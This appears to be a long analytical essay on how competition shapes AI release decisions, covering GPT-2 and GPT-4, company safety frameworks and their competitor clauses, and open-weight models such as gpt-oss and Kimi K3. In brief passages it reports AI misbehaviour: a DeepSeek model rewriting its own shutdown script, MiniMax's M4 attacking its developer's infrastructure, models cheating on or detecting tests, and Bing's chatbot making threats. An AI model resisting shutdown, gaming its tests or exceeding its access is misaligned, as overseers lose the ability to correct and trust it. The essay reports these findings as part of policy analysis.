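Some researchers accused OpenAI in 2019 of exaggerating the danger, or of staging a publicity stunt. Six years later the company half agreed with them. Its 2025 statement on safety put the GPT-2 delay down to its old assumption of a sudden jump to AGI, and described the approach as "outsized caution". (Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a slightly different wording, so the company seems to have edited the passage.)

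Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, was angry about this. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his reply that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one. He said none of this had depended on expecting a sudden jump to AGI. He thought OpenAI's new account set up a burden of proof under which worries count as alarmist and a company keeps shipping unless it has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

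The 2019 announcement, which Brundage co-signed, supports his account of the motive. In it, OpenAI discusses spam, fake news and impersonation but doesn't mention a sudden leap. OpenAI also wrote that it expected such concerns to grow over time, which sounds more like preparation for gradual progress. Brundage's account of the method is only partly right, because in February OpenAI had not committed to any later steps, and the release became iterative only in May.

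Jack Clark, another signatory, who later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. In the passages that Willison quotes, Clark thinks the team foresaw real risks but that it is very hard to predict when such risks will arrive and how severe they will be. This seems a fairer criticism than "outsized caution". The team was early, but with timing so hard to predict, waiting would have risked being late, and being early did OpenAI little harm in 2019.

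Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. GPT-2's release came fairly close to this pattern, because each version was two to three times the size of the one before and followed it within about three months. Trager doubted that OpenAI could keep the steps so small with later systems.

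OpenAI also soon stopped publishing its leading models for download. From June 2020, developers used GPT-3 through an API, which let OpenAI see what they did with it. Two years later, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, which it could hardly have learned from GPT-2's staged release.

### Seven months between training and launch

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. Copies of the company's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks, differ on whether the safety work in between took six months or eight.

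More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, tried to make GPT-4 misbehave. OpenAI began recruiting them in August, and gave them both early versions with few safeguards and later ones with more. It admitted that most of them had ties to English-speaking, Western countries, which probably affected what they looked for. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was not vastly better at hacking than earlier models.

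The released version of GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. It also scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on a test of avoiding false statements. OpenAI had trained it partly on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false. Other changes also helped, so we don't know how much of the gain came from this feedback, but it is better evidence than anything in the GPT-2 case that releasing one model can improve the next.

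Only part of the seven-month wait before GPT-4's release was a delay for safety. The training that made GPT-4 refuse some requests also made it follow instructions, and a company that cared only about sales would have done much of that training anyway. OpenAI has not published how the time was divided, so the voluntary delay could be most of the wait or little of it.

OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers in one large step, without publishing smaller versions first. Subscribers got the model on the first day, with a cap on messages, while developers joined a waiting list for the API. OpenAI withheld image input from nearly everyone.

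### ChatGPT, Bing and Bard

By then the market had changed. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 as a free "research preview". It used a GPT-3.5 model, and OpenAI's business customers had been using models of that generation for months, so the company didn't expect it to attract much attention. One widely quoted estimate put ChatGPT at 100 million users within about two months.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a first group of users the next day. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot produced insults and threats, as well as declarations of love to a New York Times journalist. Ten days after the Bing launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

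Setbacks like these should make a company hesitate to launch early, but neither company retreated. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, and Microsoft kept Bing running and gradually loosened the limit.

On March 14 Microsoft revealed that its Bing chatbot had been running on a version of GPT-4. Members of the public had therefore been talking to GPT-4 for five weeks before OpenAI officially released it. However patient OpenAI was with its own product, its partner Microsoft was in a hurry and had chosen Bing's launch date with Google in mind.

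### What the forecasters predicted

OpenAI worried that GPT-4 would speed up the race. In the system card, it defined "acceleration risk" as the danger that competition would lower safety standards, spread bad habits and bring powerful AI sooner, and gave this as one reason for the long testing period. It also recruited expert forecasters to predict how changing the launch's timing, its publicity or the way the model was sold would affect measurable signs of acceleration.

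The forecasters predicted that acceleration would fall if OpenAI waited another six months or publicised the launch more quietly than GPT-3's. OpenAI added that recent experience had shown the limits of quiet publicity, particularly when a model offers something new that anyone can easily use. That description fits ChatGPT, though OpenAI did not name it.

OpenAI did not follow the forecasters' first suggestion, which was to wait another six months. It launched GPT-4 with a live-streamed demonstration and a list of companies already using it. The system card does not explain why OpenAI chose not to wait, and it gives no figures for how much the forecasters expected the delay to help. OpenAI could fairly have argued that the race had started in November and that a delay in March would come too late to prevent it, but the forecasters still expected a delay to help.

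OpenAI published GPT-2's exact size in 2019, but for GPT-4 it withheld the size, the hardware and the details of the training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a scorecard of the company's transparency, quotes the company as citing "the competitive landscape" and safety. Secrecy about methods may well slow copying. It also protects sales, and outsiders cannot tell whether competition or safety mattered more.

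### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Dario Amodei also signed the GPT-2 announcement, before he left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. He has said that Anthropic had an early version of its model Claude before ChatGPT came out, but didn't release it for fear of starting an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as calling the decision "very commercially expensive". NDTV, reporting the same podcast interview, adds that Anthropic lost the lead in the market as a result. *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024) reproduces an earlier interview in which Amodei compared the choice to a prisoner's dilemma. The two firms in the launch game face the same dilemma when a recall is unlikely.

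These are a chief executive's recollections, and they flatter his company. But Anthropic gave much the same account in a March 2023 statement of its views on safety. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it was now starting to release Claude because public models had nearly caught up. The delay is well supported. The motive rests on Anthropic's word, although it is hard to see a commercial reason for waiting.

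Anthropic held back its chatbot to avoid starting a race, but this did not prevent one. At most it postponed the first popular chatbot from the spring of 2022 to that November. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had hurried ChatGPT out partly because they worried that rivals might release chatbots first. Anthropic had not announced its restraint, so OpenAI could not rely on it or reciprocate.

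Anthropic released Claude on March 14, 2023, the same day as GPT-4. A year later, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most of the common benchmarks.

### Costlier waiting, fewer equals

OpenAI released GPT-2 in public stages but tested GPT-4 in secret, so outsiders had no chance to prepare for GPT-4 gradually. The two processes took similar amounts of time. GPT-2 took 264 days to go from announcement to full release, and GPT-4 took about seven months to go from its first outside testers to paying subscribers. But more than three of those seven months had passed before ChatGPT came out, so the similar timing doesn't show that the commercial race made little difference.

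OpenAI had more to lose by waiting in 2023 than in 2019. In 2019 it sold nothing based on GPT-2, and the delay drew some mockery but lost it no customers. By 2023 it had paying subscribers, a partner that had just agreed to invest billions of dollars, and two large competitors with chatbots of their own. Waiting another six months to release GPT-4 would have meant lost sales and user feedback.

Surprisingly, far fewer rivals could match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in a hurry, than GPT-2, which it released patiently. More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 within about six months, and two students could do it for $50,000. Altman has put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million, and about a year passed before a competitor released a model that was clearly as good.

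The pressure to release in 2023 came from rivals who could not yet match GPT-4 but could win customers with weaker models and might catch up at any time. In hindsight, OpenAI could have followed the forecasters' advice, launched in September 2023, and still had the best model on the market for about six months. It could not have known this in March, when Google had far more money and computing power and had not released its best models.

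## Company safety rules that bend when rivals release first

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no leading developer had published rules for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. Anthropic published the first that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had them, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

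In a frontier safety policy, a company sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what safeguards it needs before release. The largest developers have written exceptions that depend on what their rivals do, which makes them easier to rush than if they kept to the rules regardless.

### From threshold to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical set of company safety rules, covers three areas (biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself), each with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in hacking if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

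Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which can ask for deeper tests by human experts. If a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must stop developing the model until it has specified them. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership can reject them.

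OpenAI accepts "trust-based access" as a safeguard, which means giving the model only to people who are unlikely to misuse it. Even when such a policy works as intended, it can therefore lead a company whose filters are too weak for general availability to release the model to fewer people.

Much in these policies depends on vague phrases like "sufficiently minimize". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than that. But vague limits make it hard for outsiders to tell when a company has loosened them.

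### OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its safeguards

OpenAI's competitor clause dates from April 2025. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical ability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of ability, but only if:

1. it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
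2. it publicly acknowledges the change;
3. it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

These conditions are real restrictions, and a company looking for an easy excuse would not have included the second. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Under the first condition, it also compares the new risk with a world in which the rival has already released its model, so a more dangerous release by the rival makes the condition easier to meet.

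The clause was one of several changes that April. OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model whose risk was above "medium" after safeguards, and it now dropped the "low" and "medium" grades. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that experts were divided over the revision. Dropping the old limit was less drastic than it may sound, because a model with High ability could already have met the limit if safeguards reduced its risk to "medium".

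Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for any ordinary release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other companies protect comparable models. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore make a release easier to approve. OpenAI does not have to show in these reviews that it is still more careful than the rival, though it promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, possibly redacted or summarised.

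OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European law, and wrote there that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic originally made a stricter promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), differs from the older ones as follows.

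| Subject | Before February 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards | It promises delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors, and would "strongly consider" it in others |
| Acceptable risk | Anthropic would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever others did | It recommends this standard to the whole industry but does not commit to meeting it alone |
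| Help with known biological and chemical weapons | Specified protections | It will maintain or improve them, whatever others do |
| Reporting | Reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It says that if one company pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

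The old promise had an exception, which the rewrite made the general rule. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi treats the policy's rewrite as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned commitments that people relied on. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made those commitments and argued for the rewrite, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments and that public goals work better. Karnofsky may be right about which kind of policy is better, but that doesn't answer Zvi's complaint, since a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt the company.

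The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of its researchers at competitive cost or help to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

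This leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. In the same situation, both firms in the launch game release early unless a recall is fairly likely.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold for AI research, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold itself. The call was already close in the summer. METR calculated from the figures in Anthropic's unredacted August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of double.

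None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's July policy covers hacking, so the policy gives little guidance on the ability that has restricted releases most in 2026.

Google DeepMind similarly described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, and wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because Google did not promise to confirm what a rival had done, announce a change or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

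### Days instead of weeks

A company can also keep its written rules but spend less time on the tests behind them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check an upcoming model, whereas GPT-4's testers had about six months. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) also reports a claim that OpenAI ran many tests on earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. It had come to rely more on automated tests, which it said could keep up with more frequent releases.

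Some safety reports also came late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 that April without one, saying it was not a frontier model. A day later, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release, and gave its research tool, deep research, as an example of having done so. The deep research report had appeared about three weeks after the first paying customers got the tool.

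By July 2026 the complaints had spread beyond OpenAI. Some outside testers told Axios that they now got days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Several testers often had to share one connection with capped use, so they could not finish large tests in time. Testing was also getting harder because models increasingly cheated or noticed that they were being tested, and the older hacking tests had become too easy. One firm wanted to build a harder test from unpublished software flaws, but these cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and the firm would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

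These reports make it likely that some testers did get less time, since people at different organisations described the same trend more than a year apart. They don't show the average, because testers with plenty of time have no reason to call a journalist. They also don't show how much the shorter tests missed, because an automated test can do in an afternoon what once took a team a week, and a small update to a well-tested model needs less checking. But some abilities take time to find. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that certain dangerous ones were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what users may later get a model to do, and a shorter round will usually underestimate this by more.

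A late safety report is even weaker evidence. Outsiders could not check the company's reasoning at launch, but the company may have done all the tests on time and been slow to write them up.

Competition is a plausible cause of this, and OpenAI's talk of a faster pace of releases fits that explanation, but it is hard to prove. Someone would have to compare test periods with rivals' launch dates, and companies rarely publish how long each tester had. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, doubts that the weeks before release are the ones to worry about. He argues that a badly behaved model can already do harm during training or internal tests, so outsiders should start testing then.

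### A downward spiral or a pointless sacrifice

The case against competitor clauses is that companies could use one another as excuses. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards collectively over time. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of some disaster from 1% to 10%. A second company then relaxes its safeguards and adds half a percentage point, which it can fairly call small next to the 10%. If eight companies reason this way, they add four points between them, although none of them made a meaningful difference by its own account. (The figures are invented.)

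OpenAI's third condition limits how far its safeguards can fall. If safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 3, OpenAI may drop to just above 3, but no lower unless the rival weakens its safeguards again. The clause by itself therefore leads companies to drift towards the least careful one. Safeguards would keep falling only if the careless company responded by weakening its own further, perhaps because it had lost the customers who came to it for fewer refusals.

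The argument for clauses that relax safety rules when rivals release first is that withholding a model sometimes protects almost nobody, as in the last weeks of GPT-2's staged release. If rivals already offered the same abilities, a company that withheld a frontier model would lose income and deny defenders a useful tool, while attackers would use the rivals' models instead.

This argument holds only if the rival's model gives the same dangerous help to the same people and stays available. A rival that runs its model on its own servers can quickly fix its filters, and a company that has lowered its own safeguards in the meantime will have added risk needlessly. Lasting availability is safest to assume for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them.

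Both sides can agree that a company should not have to give up a lot for no gain in safety, and that it should not be the only judge of whether there is a gain, because it makes money if the answer is no. If an outside body checked OpenAI's three conditions, the clause would be much less dangerous. California already allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such fines also give companies a reason to promise less in those frameworks.

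Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The spread of safety policies from one company to twelve gives his view some support, although governments helped by getting sixteen companies to promise such policies at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

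### Whether anyone has used the exceptions

No company is known to have invoked a competitor clause. If OpenAI did so, it would have to announce it. If Anthropic relied heavily on the argument that its rivals were already creating the danger, it would have to explain this in a risk report and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones move ahead, "has not yet arisen".

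That is less reassuring than it sounds because OpenAI can take rivals' weak safeguards into account in an ordinary decision without using the clause, and Anthropic removed its strictest promise before needing an exception to it.

Anthropic's most recent big decision, however, was to slow down. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment. No security incident had forced the delay, and no competitor had agreed to match it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

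Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors evidently did not panic, but the company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, and one morning's trading is poor evidence of how much a delay hurts the company. A better test will be whether customers leave if a rival launches first in 2027.

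Amodei also proposed a law that would make all companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days on its own.

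## Open-weight models: when a rival's release cannot be taken back

A rival's release constrains other developers longest when the rival publishes the weights, because those developers have to plan around a model that attackers and defenders will both have permanently.

Publishing the weights shares a model as widely as a developer can, but it also ends any staged release of that model, because the developer can no longer pause or step back. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer also loses the chance to improve the safeguards as people find ways around them. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.)

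Many users want this permanence. A US order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026, but no government could have done the same to a model on a user's own computers. Open models can also sometimes help with work that closed models' safeguards block. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate the breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on US frontier models had interfered with the investigation, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

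### DeepSeek R1 and the American reaction

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had previewed the first well-known model of this kind, o1, only four months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. A week after the release, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day.

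Altman called R1 impressive for its price and wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", a rare open admission by a chief executive that a rival had changed his company's schedule. This doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any safety work. Its next reasoning model, o3-mini, came out on January 31, roughly on the schedule Altman had given before R1 appeared. Competition more clearly widened access to the model. Within days of R1's release, Altman announced that people on ChatGPT's free tier would get o3-mini, their first reasoning model from OpenAI.

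Altman also told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. Amodei, by contrast, argued that R1 fitted the expected trend of falling costs and called for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

R1 probably frightened US companies more than it hurt their sales. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding tasks that earn Anthropic its money.

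### OpenAI attacks its own model

In March 2025 Altman promised an open-weight language model, OpenAI's first since GPT-2. In June he postponed it, saying only that the researchers had found something unexpected and needed more time. On July 11 he postponed it again for more safety tests, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Chinese company Moonshot published its open model Kimi K2 the same day. OpenAI released its model, gpt-oss, on August 5, about three weeks later than planned.

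OpenAI therefore accepted a delay for safety while a rival went ahead, which one would not expect from the race argument. But the delay did little harm to OpenAI's business. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a much stronger model that it kept closed and could charge for.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Other developers had mostly measured how often the released version of an open model refused dangerous requests. That tells us little about what an attacker could do by altering the model, so the OpenAI team trained private copies of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from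 scratch.

The copy that almost never refused kept its general abilities. The biology copy scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's own tests and lower on the others. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3. The hacking copy was weaker than o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reached the same verdict on the altered gpt-oss.

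OpenAI also asked how much risk gpt-oss would add to that of models people could already download. It gave this marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because it could not usefully intervene afterwards. The altered model scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's updated R1 on the SecureBio tests. But OpenAI found that on most biology tests, at least one other open model already did as well as the ordinary gpt-oss, or nearly as well. It concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

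If anything, this method made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to rival models than it was. The team did not give the rivals the same extra training, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. Kimi K2 and a new version of Alibaba's Qwen3 also came out too late for the SecureBio tests.

OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, hoping to leave out hazardous knowledge. The cut had no clear effect, since the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability and no such cut. This result was discouraging for open-weight safety in general, because leaving knowledge out is one of the few precautions that can still work after a model is downloaded.

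Because gpt-oss passed both tests, OpenAI did not have to decide which one mattered more. That decision is hard when a model is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little risk because an equally dangerous one is already public. Releasing such a model also raises the baseline for the next developer's comparison, and the baseline stays raised because open weights cannot be recalled.

### How many months behind?

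The best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. To allow for error, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

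That rule favors open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, between GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) at 153.5. The margins of error for Kimi and Gemini overlap so much that the 5% rule would probably treat them as equal. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months.

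In the latest estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on its hacking index, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This estimate covers only hacking. The table compares it with others, including one from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Published | Source | What it compared | Lag |
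|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
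| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch suspects that makers of open models do this more. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in May CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, the same month Epoch published its figure of four months.

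These comparisons mostly leave out models that companies have not released, so open models are further behind the best existing models than the comparisons show. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, whereas a determined attacker would.

A single figure also doesn't show that an open model can match the frontier in one hacking skill and be well behind in another. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's public description of its model, reports that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4, against 78.0 for Fable 5 and 76.5 for Sol.

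### Chinese developers begin to hold back

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to its own customers on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third on an independent index of general ability, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost a third as much as Fable 5.

AISI and CAISI tested K3 during those eleven days and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the weights were released. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. In a staged release, the developer might have used such findings to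 change the next step, but Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish K3's weights. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that within days of the launch, the company had so little spare computing power that it stopped taking new subscribers. Publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own chips. Leicht expects scarce chips to narrow access, but a company may respond to the same shortage by giving away a model it cannot serve, if the model earns it prestige and partners.

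Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3 that August. It had trained the model to find flaws, and the model's hacking ability grew "faster than we expected". Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and in the meantime gave access only to selected security partners. This was a small staged release, although two weeks gives defenders little time for repairs. Axios notes that Z.ai admitted it would have no control over the model once the weights were released.

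DeepSeek went further on December 3, 2026, with written rules. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains the three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to each type of risk:

- Level 1 models are weaker than the best open model, and DeepSeek may publish them after ordinary safety tests.
- Level 2 models match or beat the best open model but not the leading closed ones. They need further analysis, stricter precautions and approval from an ethics committee.
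- Level 3 models match or beat the leading closed ones. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

Approval to offer a model on DeepSeek's website or API does not cover releasing its weights. If DeepSeek plans to publish a model, it tests the model without the filters that run on its servers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in outside tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% with them.

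These tiers make marginal risk a standing rule, so a model's tier depends on what others have published as well as on the harm it could do. This has a weakness that the gpt-oss release did not test: once any company publishes a Level 2 model, an equally capable one is no longer clearly ahead of the field, and a slightly weaker one falls to Level 1. DeepSeek still requires safety tests at Level 1.

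That same month, MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, left some abilities out of the public version of its M4 model. It offers them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). During testing and training, M4 had broken published encryption schemes and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. Nobody outside the company has yet shown how well the public version prevents users from accessing those abilities.

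### The dispute over copying

Distillation gives US companies a reason to narrow access even if they do not fear hackers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique in talks that July, according to a November Reuters report.

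Distillation is standard practice, at least within a company, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models, so the two sides are partly arguing about different things. They also disagree about how much distillation has helped China narrow the gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

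Some evidence fits the US view. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the two models score almost the same on Epoch's index. Copying could explain the difference in computing. But developers also had almost six months after GPT-5's release to improve their training methods, and the figure for GPT-5 is a rough guess.

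The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats K3's weakness at hacking as support for the claim by Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's model. Distillation could explain the weakness if the copied outputs contained little hacking, since Anthropic blocks much of it, but the weakness is equally consistent with Moonshot not having trained K3 to hack. GLM-5.3 is some evidence against the view that copying explains most of the progress. Z.ai kept the same base model as GLM-5.2 and more than doubled its score at building attacks through further training, which included practice on hacking tasks. Copied answers might have helped at some stage, but tighter access to US models would not stop a company from setting up this kind of practice.

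In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin rejects the idea that copying explains most Chinese advances, noting that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. That shows they could make progress without copying, but it doesn't show that they did.

The answer affects how much a company gains by restricting its best model. Francis (2026) argues in Palladium that if foreign rivals can distil any public model, it may not be in America's interest to sell the next one. The government could pay for the strongest models and keep them, leaving weakened versions to the public. If distillation is only one of several causes of rivals' progress, the United States would give up most of the benefits of wide access and gain perhaps a few months on its rivals.

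### Beijing's draft export controls

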